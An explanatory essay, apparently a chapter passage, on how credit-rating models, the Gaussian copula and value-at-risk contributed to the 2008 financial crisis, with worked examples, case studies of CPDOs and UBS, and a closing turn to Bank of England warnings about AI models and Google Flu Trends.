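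Such bonds usually come in tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) gives typical sizes. An equity tranche worth 5 percent of the pool takes the first losses, and a mezzanine tranche worth 15 percent takes the next. The senior tranche, worth 80 percent, loses money only after the other two are worthless. If the pool loses 12 percent of its value, the equity investors lose everything and the mezzanine investors lose nearly half, while the senior investors lose nothing.

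A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) divides a pool of bonds or loans in the same way, and the pool may consist of tranches from other deals. The CDOs that did the most damage held tranches, often mezzanine ones, of mortgage-backed securities and repackaged most of their value as new senior tranches.

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rate each tranche. AAA is the highest grade, and BBB is the lowest of the main "investment grades", below which many investors may not buy. Griffin and Tang (2009) report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that Fitch allowed a AAA tranche of a CDO at most a 0.08 percent chance of loss over seven years, or 1 in 1,250. They also found that AAA ratings covered 84 percent of the rated value of CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, compared with 12 percent for corporate bonds.

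Dividing a pool twice makes the second set of tranches much more fragile. Suppose a CDO buys one slice from each of 100 mortgage pools, and each slice absorbs its pool's losses between 5 and 10 percent. The top 75 percent of the CDO is rated AAA. Each mortgage pool also has its own AAA bond, which loses money only after the pool has lost 20 percent.

| Loss in every mortgage pool | Loss on the pools' AAA bonds | Loss on the slices the CDO holds | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranche |
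|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 8% | 0 | 60% | 47% |
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

An increase in mortgage losses from 6 to 10 percent destroys the CDO's AAA tranche but leaves the AAA bonds untouched, because they have a thick cushion beneath them. The CDO's AAA tranche is safe only if the pools do badly at different times. If a quarter of the pools lost 10 percent and the rest lost less than 5, for example, the CDO's lower tranches would absorb the whole loss.

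### How correlation moves risk to the senior tranche

If two loans each have a 10 percent chance of default and default independently, a senior tranche that loses money only when both default has a 1 percent chance of loss. If the loans always default together, that chance rises to 10 percent, while the chance of loss for a junior tranche that loses money when either loan defaults falls from 19 percent to 10. The expected number of defaults is 0.2 in both cases, so correlation moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the total. A model can therefore predict the average default rate perfectly and still understate the senior tranche's risk tenfold if it wrongly treats the loans as independent.

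To estimate such risks for large pools, agencies and banks used versions of the Gaussian copula, a formula that combines the default probabilities of separate borrowers into a forecast for all of them. In its simplest form, each borrower has a financial strength Y, where

Y = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·E

M is the state of the market, which affects every borrower, and E is the borrower's own luck. Both are independent draws from a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation ρ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the market matters compared with luck. A borrower defaults if Y falls below a threshold, which the model places so that the overall chance of default is p. For a given market state M, each borrower's chance of default is then

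Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ))

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. In a very large pool of similar loans, this chance is also the share that defaults.

Suppose p is 5 percent and the market has its worst year in 1,000, when M is −3.09. If ρ is 0.1, the formula gives Φ((−1.645 + 0.977)/0.949), or about 24 percent. If ρ is 0.3, it gives about 52 percent. The table adds two other values of ρ.

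| Correlation ρ | Defaults in a middling year (M = 0) | Defaults in a one-in-1,000 bad year | Yearly chance that over half the loans default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.1 | 4% | 24% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 52% | 1 in 750 |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 88% | 1 in 60 |

All four pools have the same average default rate, but those whose loans move together more closely look safer in a typical year. A forecaster with a few years of quiet data may therefore underestimate both p and ρ. An error in p also causes a proportionally larger error in the estimated risk to the senior tranche. With ρ at 0.3, doubling p from 5 to 10 percent raises the chance that over half the loans default from 1 in 750 to about 1 in 100.

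The formula is also a drastic simplification. A CDO based on 125 companies has 7,750 pairs of companies, and each pair could have its own correlation. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti point out in *Credit Models and the Crisis* (2009) that the market replaced all 7,750 correlations with a single number when it valued a tranche.

### Why the safest tranches are the hardest to rate

Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve, used this kind of model to compare a single loan with several senior tranches, all with about a 0.9 percent chance of default. In the worst 2 percent of years, the chance of default rose to about 8 percent for the loan and 46 percent for a senior tranche backed by a very large pool. Since 46 percent of 2 percent is about 0.9 percent, those years accounted for virtually all of that tranche's risk, compared with about a sixth of the loan's.

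A larger pool did not solve the problem. Pooling removes the effects of individual bad luck, so a senior tranche can reach the same rating with a thinner cushion. In Heitfield's example, a tranche backed by 25 loans needed a cushion of 20 percent, while one backed by a vast pool needed only 18 percent. The tranche backed by the vast pool was more likely to fail in a bad year because its thinner cushion gave less protection against the risk that pooling could not remove.

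Investors could not have learned of this even from accurate ratings, because ratings measure only average risk. Standard & Poor's nevertheless said in 2007 that a AAA rating meant the same credit quality for every type of debt.

The ratings of senior tranches are also more likely to be wrong. All loans observed in the same year share one value of M, so even a million of them provide only one observation of the market. Heitfield simulated a forecaster who knew ρ exactly and had 30 years of data on a limitless number of loans. Ninety percent of the estimates of a senior tranche's risk still fell between a third and double the true figure. The forecaster needed about six times as many years of data for the tranche as for a single loan of the same risk.

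Estimating the risk of a collateralized debt obligation is even harder when the correlation between its assets is unknown. *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations* (Heitfield, 2008) gives an example in which an analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.15 when the true value is 0.20 understates the risk of one senior tranche by more than half. The same mistake has no effect on the default probability of an ordinary bond. The errors tended to be worse when the pool contained safer bonds, because safe bonds rarely default, so there is little evidence of how often they default together.

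### The AAA notes that defaulted within eight months

In 2006 banks introduced the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a product with no tranches. The fund behind it sold insurance against defaults by large companies, at first covering debt worth up to 15 times the cash its investors had put in. If the fund lost money, it sold more insurance to try to win the money back. The first notes paid about 2 percentage points more than the rate at which banks lent to one another, and Standard & Poor's rated them AAA.

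The main danger was a rise in the price of the insurance, known as the spread, because a fund that has already sold insurance at a lower price loses money when the price goes up. The rating therefore depended on a forecast of spreads. Gordy and Willemann (2010) tested this forecast in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*. They started the Standard & Poor's model in March 2007, when the spread was 0.32 percent, and simulated the following year 10 million times. The spread did not rise above 1.02 percent in any simulation, but the actual spread reached 1.45 percent in February 2008.

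The Moody's model did no better. Moody's gave its highest rating to a CPDO that the bank UBS arranged in March 2007 and that insured only financial companies. The rating implied a less than 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year, but the notes defaulted that November. Gordy and Willemann ran 20 million simulations of the model, and the spreads for three grades of company never all reached that November's levels at the same time, even though those levels were broadly similar to those of 2002.

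The two agencies had built different models but made much the same error, possibly because their data had the same gap. The two spread indices that most CPDOs used began trading only in October 2003 and June 2004, so neither included the turmoil of 2002. But there was a warning even in the quiet years, because between June 2004 and June 2007 day-to-day changes in the spread had nearly twice the variance that the Standard & Poor's model assumed.

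The *Financial Times* reported that a coding error at Moody's had also raised some CPDO ratings by up to four grades, and that when staff corrected it, they made two other changes that kept the rating at AAA. Gordy and Willemann could not identify the changes for certain, so they tried reversing several plausible ones. In every version, the three spreads still never reached the crisis levels together.

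Investors could have consulted other forecasts. Before the crisis, Fitch concluded that the first CPDOs did not deserve even an AA rating. A smaller agency, DBRS, thought that reasonable models could justify BBB as easily as AAA. CPDOs never seem to have become a large part of the insurance market, so these very bad forecasts did far less damage than the errors about mortgages.

### Predicted and realised losses

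Losses on mortgage bonds and CDOs were very different, though many accounts of 2008 treat the two as a single failure. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, identified 727 CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities and estimated what their investors would eventually lose. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, measured losses up to 2013 on mortgage bonds without a government-sponsored guarantee. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* and a blog post, *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), are shorter and give further figures from Ospina and Uhlig's paper.

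| Securities | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 727 CDOs, all tranches | About $420 billion of $641 billion, or 66% | Cordell and colleagues |
| Mortgage bonds, all ratings | Under $350 billion, or about 6.5% | NBER |
| Mortgage bonds rated AAA | 2.3% | Ospina and Uhlig |
| Subprime mortgage bonds rated AAA | 0.42% | *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* |

Ospina and Uhlig conclude that agencies misrated AAA mortgage bonds only modestly, which challenges the common belief that bad ratings of these bonds were a major cause of the crisis. They accept that even a 0.42 percent loss may be large for a AAA security. It is at least five times the expected loss if the chance of any loss is 0.08 percent. But a single housing crash can't refute a forecast that allows for small losses in very bad years.

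The CDO ratings can't be defended in the same way. If two-thirds of the value of all these deals disappeared, most of their AAA investors must have suffered heavy losses, which their ratings implied were almost impossible. The invented CDO above suggests why the results differed so much. Mortgage losses of 6 to 10 percent barely affect a bond with a thick cushion, but they can wipe out a CDO built from the slices beneath it.

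Downgrades and market prices are poor substitutes for these figures. By 2009 Standard & Poor's had downgraded 27 percent by value of the AAA mortgage bonds it had rated from 2005 to 2007. Heitfield also shows that AAA mortgage bonds issued in 2007 were trading at half their face value by mid-2008. Part of that fall came from a shortage of buyers and a greater fear of risk rather than expected defaults. The market's forecast had probably gone from far too optimistic to far too pessimistic. Investors who could wait for borrowers to repay lost much less on average than those who had to sell, but this took years to become clear.

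### How the errors lined up

The agencies had little evidence about how mortgage securities default together. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that when Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO Evaluator software in November 2001, it set the correlation between two mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry. The true correlation between subprime securities was probably far higher, because they depended on the same housing market and each contained thousands of loans, which averaged out much of the risk particular to individual borrowers.

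The agencies divided their work in a way that made this harder to see. One group rated the mortgage securities, using default records that went back only to the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices with one mild recession. Another group used those ratings to rate the CDOs built from the securities, so its forecast included any error in the first group's forecast as well as its own error about correlation.

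Anyone could download the agencies' software, so CDO builders knew in advance what rating a deal would get. Two of them told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-paying securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. The highest-paying securities are usually the ones traders consider riskiest.

This kind of search can turn scattered errors into a shared one. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 securities a 5 percent chance of default, when half have a 3 percent chance and half have a 7 percent chance. The model is right on average. But if traders can tell the two halves apart, the riskier half will pay more, and a builder who picks the 100 highest-paying securities will pick only from that half. With ρ at 0.3, the chance that over half the builder's pool defaults is then about 1 in 280, instead of the 1 in 750 that the model predicts.

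Demand from CDO builders also changed the loans. Before CDOs became popular, buyers of mezzanine mortgage tranches usually examined the underlying loans closely. CDO builders displaced these buyers and cared mainly about the rating, so lenders had less reason to turn down doubtful borrowers. The market was relying on records from a period of more careful lending, and that reliance helped make the records out of date.

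So the errors were correlated, even though no model aimed to make them so, because the loans shared a housing market, the ratings shared data and assumptions, and people with goals searched for whatever the models underpriced. That search is a problem for the view that harm from models without goals stays limited. A faulty model does not exploit its own mistakes, but people who can profit from them will if they can see how the model works.

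### Whether the agency followed its model

If an agency's staff overrode its model, they were partly responsible for the error. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three large agencies. On average, the agency's model would have rated 63.4 percent of a deal AAA, but 75.5 percent actually received that rating.

| Fifth of CDOs, by the model's AAA share | Model's AAA share | Actual AAA share |
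|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest | About 85% | 85.3% |

Agencies made the largest upward adjustments to the CDOs that scored worst in the model. They said that their ratings also took account of a manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash, but these factors explained almost none of the adjustments. The adjustments didn't make the ratings more accurate, and CDOs with larger ones were more likely to be downgraded by July 2009.

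Griffin and Tang also found that the agency departed from its published rating standard. Until about April 2007, more than 90 percent of the AAA tranches met only the published limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either departure, tranches of the same size would have received BBB ratings on average and been worth about 20 percent less, a difference of $86 billion across the sample.

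This is strong evidence that the model did not determine the ratings by itself, but weaker evidence that the departures from it caused the mortgage CDOs to fail. Staff stayed closer to the model when rating CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities, where the adjustment averaged 8.1 points, than when rating CDOs backed by company loans, where it averaged 16. Yet by July 2009 the agency had downgraded 79 percent of the AAA tranches in the asset-backed group, compared with 30 percent in the company-loan group.

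By a rough calculation, following the model's output would have helped AAA investors only a little. On average, 79.8 percent of a mortgage-type CDO was rated AAA. If the whole deal lost 66 percent, as Cordell and colleagues estimated for the market, the lower tranches would absorb the first 20.2 points and the AAA investors would lose about 57 percent of their money. Following both the model and the published standard would have cut the AAA share to about 69 percent, but the AAA investors would still have lost about 50 percent. This calculation combines averages from two different samples, but the difference in losses is small enough to suggest that the model's inputs were the larger problem.

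### Whether bankers believed the formula

Some bank and hedge fund modellers were critical of the Gaussian copula before the crisis, although journalists' later name for it, "the formula that killed Wall Street", suggests that bankers trusted it blindly. MacKenzie and Spears had interviewed eight modellers by then, so hindsight did not influence the answers. Five gave an opinion of the formula, and four of those opinions were negative. One of the four critics, who had helped to develop the formula, called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth modeller came closest to defending it but admitted that it gave extreme events too low a probability.

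They objected mainly that the formula was internally inconsistent. All the tranches of one CDO depend on the same pool, so a single value of ρ should reproduce all their market prices. But traders always needed a higher value for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. Brigo and colleagues had published a warning about this in 2006, and practitioners held a conference that year on what should replace the formula.

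Banks kept using it for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 and the bank's model values it at 95. If the accountants accept the model, the bank can record the profit of 5 immediately, and it counts towards the trader's bonus that year. Otherwise the bank records 0.5 a year, and the trader will probably have left before the deal ends. Accountants were most likely to accept the model that every other bank used.

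A trader with a better model would have faced other obstacles. The bank's risk controllers also used the standard formula to judge whether a deal was properly protected against price changes, so correct protection could look like a mistake. Each month a service called Totem asked banks to price the same imaginary CDOs and let them compare the results, which made unusual prices easy to spot. J.P. Morgan's modellers invented the version of the formula that became standard, but the bank adopted it only about a year later, because everyone else was using it.

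These users got a fairly cheap warning in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford and the prices of different CDO tranches moved in opposite directions. Several hedge funds and some banks took large losses on trades that were balanced according to the formula. On some days no value of ρ could reproduce the market's prices, but no major change in modelling followed.

The sceptics mostly worked on CDOs based on company debt, where they used the formula every day, so their doubts do not show that bankers knew the AAA ratings of mortgage CDOs were false. Other departments often handled the mortgage deals, and many buyers left the analysis to the rating agencies. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, the person responded with a blank stare. MacKenzie and Spears report losses on company-debt CDOs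 of around $1 billion at a bank, which is serious but survivable. Losses on mortgage-type CDOs were $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

The damage done by the same family of formulas therefore varied greatly with how people used it. The desks that distrusted it tested it against market prices every day and offset many of their risks. The firms with the largest losses relied on ratings based on it, which showed neither the value of ρ nor how much depended on it.

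### What correct ratings would have changed

The two questions applied to the Grand Forks flood can also separate the models' part in the CDO losses from the institutions' part. Under the same rules and incentives, correct ratings would probably have prevented much of the loss. The AAA tranches would have been far smaller, and investors who could buy only highly rated debt would have had to refuse the rest. Fewer CDO builders would have competed for mezzanine tranches, so lenders would also have found it harder to sell their worst loans.

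But every agency whose rating investors accepted would have had to forecast correctly. Griffin and Tang explain that a bank unhappy with one agency's assessment could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. This limits how much a better model at one agency could have helped, and it makes the payment system part of the cause.

Different rules could also have prevented some of the loss, even with the same errors in the models. Agencies could have published how each AAA tranche would perform in a severe housing slump. Heitfield did this for a hypothetical tranche using only the standard formula. After the crisis, Standard & Poor's began to publish forecasts for stressed conditions, and Moody's began to show how much its ratings depended on their assumptions. Regulators could have required these disclosures earlier, since economists already understood the danger. Donnelly and Embrechts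 quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who warned in 1992 that banks did not understand the importance of correlation or the possibility that prices could fall.

The models and the institutions were therefore joint causes, but the evidence suggests that the models contributed more than the strong institutional view holds. Staff discretion made the ratings worse, but the mortgage CDOs would have failed badly even if the agency had followed its model exactly. Correct ratings would have changed who held the losses and how much those investors had borrowed on the assumption that there would be none, but they could not have kept house prices from falling or made every borrower able to pay.

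## How losses spread in 2008 and how much was recovered

Many holders of AAA mortgage securities had bought them with borrowed money, so they could not wait for homeowners to repay. Cordell and colleagues estimate that mortgage-type CDOs eventually lost about $420 billion. In 2013 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the crisis cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in lost output, or 14 to 33 times as much. Falling house prices would have caused some of that damage without any CDOs. But when American shares lost more than $5 trillion after 2000, the recession was mild, partly because shareholders had borrowed much less against their shares.

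Because the banks had borrowed, they had to sell when prices fell, and their sales pushed prices down further. A second type of model, value at risk, helped determine how much they had borrowed and how much they had to sell.

### How value at risk is calculated

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, define value at risk (VaR) as the smallest loss L for which a bank's chance of losing more than L is below a fixed level, such as 1 percent. VaR does not show how far losses could exceed L. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that an asset with a VaR of $1 million might have a maximum loss of $1.1 million or $100 million.

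The simplest way to calculate VaR is to apply the price changes from a past window to what the bank holds now and sort the resulting losses. Suppose a bank uses the last 50 weeks. Each week is 2 percent of the window, so the only loss exceeded less than 1 percent of the time is the worst one. The bank has $40 million of capital, which is its own money and absorbs losses before its lenders lose anything. It does not allow VaR to exceed a quarter of its capital.

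If the worst week in the window was a 1 percent fall, the bank can hold $1 billion of assets, because 1 percent of $1 billion is $10 million. Then the price falls 2 percent in a week. The table compares this bank with one whose window happened to include an earlier 2 percent fall.

| | Calm window | Window with an earlier 2% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Position allowed at the start | $1,000 million | $500 million |
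| Loss in the bad week | $20 million | $10 million |
| Capital left | $20 million | $30 million |
| Position allowed afterwards | $250 million | $375 million |
| Assets the bank has to sell | $730 million | $115 million |

The first bank has to sell about three-quarters of its assets after a 2 percent fall in their price, because its capital has halved and its measured risk has doubled. Each change alone would halve the position it may hold. Measuring risk over a calm window had already made the bank's loss larger, by allowing it a position twice as large as the other bank's.

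The table's figures are correct only if the bank can sell the $730 million of assets at the going price. If many banks have similar holdings and similar windows, they all need to sell in the same week. Suppose their sales push the price down another 2 percent. The first bank loses $5 million on the assets it keeps and about $7 million on those it sells as the price falls. It now has less than $8 million of capital and is allowed to hold less than $100 million of assets, so it has to sell again. The original fall cost it $20 million, and the forced sales have already cost it another $12 million.

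### When everyone has to sell

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) compares this process to the wobble that closed London's Millennium Bridge soon after it opened in 2000. Each time the bridge moved, everyone on it shifted their weight at once to keep their balance, which made it move more. The engineers had presumably assumed that thousands of people walking at random would never fall into step. In later tests, the bridge barely moved with up to 156 people on it, but adding ten more made the wobble grow sharply.

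VaR models similarly assume that a bank's own trades do not affect the prices it is forecasting. This is nearly true when banks hold different assets and trade for different reasons, but not when they all sell together. VaR is therefore a case of performative prediction, though an unusual one, because a low forecast of risk encourages borrowing that raises the true risk.

The stock market crash of October 1987 had already shown how quickly this could happen. Funds worth about $100 billion, some 3 percent of the market, followed "portfolio insurance", a set of formulas for selling shares as prices fell. After three days of falls, the formulas called for about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only $4 billion by the weekend. They still had about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash.

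In 2001 Daníelsson and colleagues warned international regulators that basing capital rules on VaR could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. When cautious banks sell, bolder institutions normally buy at the lower price and stop the fall. But if the same rule limits everyone, the bolder institutions have also reached their limits and cannot buy. The evidence came from simulations, which showed that such a crash was possible but not how likely it was.

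Regulators can interrupt the process by suspending a rule. British life insurers had to show that they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the market, a test that could force them to sell shares after a large fall. Danielsson and Shin write that the authorities suspended the test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the regulator loosened it in 2002 to prevent forced sales.

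The record of 2008 looks much like the theory. Adrian and Shin studied eight large American banks, including Lehman Brothers and Citibank. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the banks' average leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, fell by more than five times its pre-crisis standard deviation. VaR per dollar of assets rose steeply during the crisis, but the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed, as one would expect if the banks were cutting their assets to keep VaR in line with capital. VaR per dollar peaked in June 2009, six months after the market's measure of risk, because the worst weeks were still in the window of data used to calculate it. Banks following these models therefore still had reason to hold back after the panic had begun to ease.

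It is harder to show that VaR caused the sales. Adrian and Shin suggest instead that lenders limit a bank's borrowing to keep its chance of failure constant. On that account, frightened lenders would have forced the banks to shrink even if nobody had calculated VaR. Among the five investment banks in the sample, over the whole period, leverage fell by about a quarter when VaR per dollar doubled, whereas a strict VaR rule would have halved leverage. The models probably amplified a contraction that the lenders would have started anyway.

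### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

In April 2008, the large Swiss bank UBS gave its shareholders a 50-page account of how it had lost $38 billion. According to Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008), the bank admitted it had set no overall limit on the assets it was storing to turn into CDOs. In the second quarter of 2007, the CDO desk ignored the bank's own analysis of the market, bought billions of dollars more, and asked for higher limits.

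The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated and confirmed UBS's conclusions. Its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) puts the bank's total write-downs to the middle of 2008 at about $42.8 billion. Roughly half came from "super senior" tranches, which rank above the other AAA tranches of a CDO. UBS built CDOs to sell, but these tranches paid so little interest that few investors wanted them, so the bank kept them and held $50 billion of them by the start of the crisis.

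Hardly any of this appeared in UBS's risk figures. Staff relied too heavily on the AAA ratings and treated the tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to VaR, so key internal reports left them out. The reports also omitted any position that UBS had hedged, although some hedges covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of the position's value. On $50 billion, such a hedge would have covered at most $2 billion, while the write-downs on super senior tranches reached $21.7 billion. Because VaR was low, international rules also required UBS to hold little capital against these positions.

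UBS had several safeguards besides VaR, including stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis. But the commission found that all these safeguards used the same optimistic assumptions, and that staff had rejected harsher ones as unrealistic. The wrong ratings therefore caused several checks to fail at once, a common-mode error of the kind Sagan described in nuclear safety. The bank had also planned to sell a separate reserve of AAA securities within a month if it needed cash, but it could not do so at an acceptable price and lost $1.99 billion on them.

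Past performance gave little warning. At UBS, a good average hid errors that all came when they could do the most damage. A bank should lose more than its daily 99 percent VaR on about one trading day in 100, or roughly 22 days between the start of 1999 and September 2007. UBS had 16 such days, so on average its model looked slightly too cautious. But all 16 came in the last three months, as *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, reported at the time.

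UBS removed its American mortgage positions from VaR at the start of 2008. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that the bank told investors VaR was unsuitable for assets it could not easily sell. In its second-quarter report, UBS (2008) still disclosed 11 more days on which losses exceeded VaR, largely because prices that had moved together had begun to diverge.

The commission found no evidence that managers knew about the danger and ignored it for the sake of their bonuses. They kept adding super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007 because they believed the bank was well protected. This is evidence against the idea that the models were only an excuse. A limit on the dollar amount of these tranches UBS could hold could still have prevented much of the loss, because it would not have depended on the ratings being right. The commission notes that most of the bank's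 business lines had no such limit.

### What the crisis cost and how long recovery took

In April 2010 the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks worldwide would write off $2.3 trillion between 2007 and 2010, half a trillion dollars less than it had expected six months earlier. The wider damage is easiest to follow in the United States, where official statistics date both the fall and the recovery.

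| United States | Fall | Return to the level before the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | About 4%, to mid-2009 | By 2011 |
| Jobs | 8.7 million, to early 2010 | 2014 |
| Unemployment | Rose from 5% to 10%, October 2009 | Late 2015 |
| Total household wealth, before inflation | Nearly $11 trillion | By 2013 |
| Wealth of the median family, after inflation | 39% between 2007 and 2010 | Between 2019 and 2022 |

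The two rows on wealth differ because share prices recovered much faster than house prices. Wealthy families own most shares, while a typical family's main asset is its home. Total wealth therefore recovered years before the median family's wealth did.

Returning to an earlier level also does not make up for what people would have earned in the meantime. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2018 that the economy was unlikely ever to return to its earlier path, and that this would cost the average American about $70,000 over a lifetime. The estimate depends on how fast the economy is assumed to have grown without the crisis. Productivity growth had begun to slow a few years before 2008, so the crisis may have caused less of the loss than a projection from the boom years would suggest.

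Some people bore lasting losses. By January 2011, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million were in the process or seriously behind on their payments. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that men who lost a steady job in a mass layoff when unemployment was above 8 percent lost earnings worth 2.8 years of their previous pay over the following decades, compared with 1.4 years for those laid off when unemployment was below 6 percent. Their data came from earlier recessions, but unemployment also stayed above 8 percent from early 2009 until the second half of 2012.

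The effect on health is less clear. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler estimated in 2014 that the recession led to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America between 2008 and 2010. But in 2024 Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared American regions that the recession hit to different degrees and found that it reduced the overall death rate by about 2 percent, partly because less economic activity meant cleaner air. Both findings can be true, because suicides can rise while total deaths fall.

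It is uncertain how much of this harm the models caused. Their share is probably largest in the losses of banks like UBS and in those banks' subsequent cuts in lending, and smaller in the foreclosures, which depended more on house prices, loan terms and unemployment.

### Who stopped the selling and who paid

Banks can stop selling assets if someone lends to them against the ones that nobody will buy. Central banks could do this because they create their own currency and cannot run out of it. The Federal Reserve lent to American banks and also supplied dollars to foreign central banks, whose countries' banks had borrowed heavily in dollars. Its loans to foreign central banks peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008, and they repaid them in full.

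Loans do not replace capital that a bank has lost, so governments also supplied capital. The US Treasury invested about $245 billion in banks and eventually received about $275 billion back. The Swiss government put 6 billion francs into UBS in October 2008 and sold its stake at a profit the next year. The Swiss National Bank also financed a fund that took over about $39 billion of UBS's troubled assets. By 2013 the fund had repaid its loan in full, and the central bank had made a profit.

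The Swiss fund is good evidence that part of the loss in 2008 was reversible. Unlike UBS, the fund had time to hold the assets until prices recovered or borrowers repaid. If the bank had been forced to sell during the panic, its loss would have been permanent and the later gain would have gone to the buyers.

Despite these profits, the rescue had a cost, because governments took risks that no private investor would have accepted at the same price. Including that risk, the economist Deborah Lucas estimated in 2019 that the American bailouts cost about $500 billion, mostly to support the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The main beneficiaries were those who had lent to financial firms without collateral. Homeowners received less help. The government's main programme to reduce mortgage payments aimed to help three to four million families, but gave fewer than two million a lasting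 reduction.

Ordinary institutions also kept working. Almost 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013, but nobody lost an insured deposit. The failures cost the deposit insurance fund about $73 billion, which it recovers through charges on the surviving banks. Courts still enforced contracts, payments still went through, and parliaments could pass emergency laws within weeks. A nuclear war started by a false alarm would have destroyed many of these institutions, which is one reason a financial loss of trillions can be easier to recover from than a far smaller physical loss.

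### Warnings about shared AI models

In April 2025 the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend too cheaply or to the wrong borrowers. This shared error would resemble the mistaken ratings. The Bank also warned that AI trading could lead firms to act together, even unintentionally, in ways that make markets less stable, a danger similar to forced selling.

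Checking each bank's models separately would not be enough to reveal a shared error. The Bank of England's 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes the Bank's 2023 principles for managing model risk, which apply to individual banks and cover AI. It also describes a separate programme that studies the effect of AI on the financial system as a whole.

Many banks may also rely on the same outside supplier. British law lets the government designate such suppliers as critical, which puts them under the supervision of financial regulators. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that these powers were "sitting unused" (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). A Treasury minister replied that the government expected to make its first designations that year.

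National rules can address only part of the problem. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). In the 2008 crisis, for example, UBS was a Swiss bank, but most of its losses came from American mortgages.

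The Bank of England's latest warning is about AI agents, which can trade or make payments themselves. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026 what might happen if agents at different firms responded to similar information. The Bank warned that they could make price swings larger and cash harder to obtain. Unlike the models of 2008, agents have goals, and they could also sell faster than any trading desk. A fixed limit on the size of a position, which UBS lacked, would restrain them too, provided that no model's output could raise it.

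## Google Flu Trends and the value of an independent measurement

At UBS, the stress tests failed along with the main risk model because both used the same optimistic assumptions. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels from web searches, also made large errors, but doctors' reports contradicted its estimates within weeks. People who think models without goals do only limited harm expect errors to come to light this way, before they do much damage.

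Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the percentage of visits to doctors that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but it collected reports from nearly 3,000 health-care providers and needed a week or two to publish the results. Google could produce an estimate in about a day.

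### Choosing 45 searches from 50 million

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe building the model from weekly counts of the 50 million most common American searches, on any subject, and CDC figures for nine regions over 128 weeks between 2003 and 2007. A program fitted 450 million models to test how well each search alone could predict the CDC figure in each region. It scored each search on weeks left out of the fitting and ranked the searches by their average correlation with the CDC figures. It then added together the highest-ranked searches, and the top 45 gave the best predictions.

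The final model was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that match one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share is its log-odds. The model had only two fitted numbers, β₀ and β₁, which were the same for every region. If β₁ is 1, doubling the odds of a flu search doubles the estimated odds of a flu visit, whether the people searching are ill or just worried.

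The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures used to fit the model. For 42 later weeks that were not used in the fitting, the correlation was 0.97.

### Why a close match could mislead

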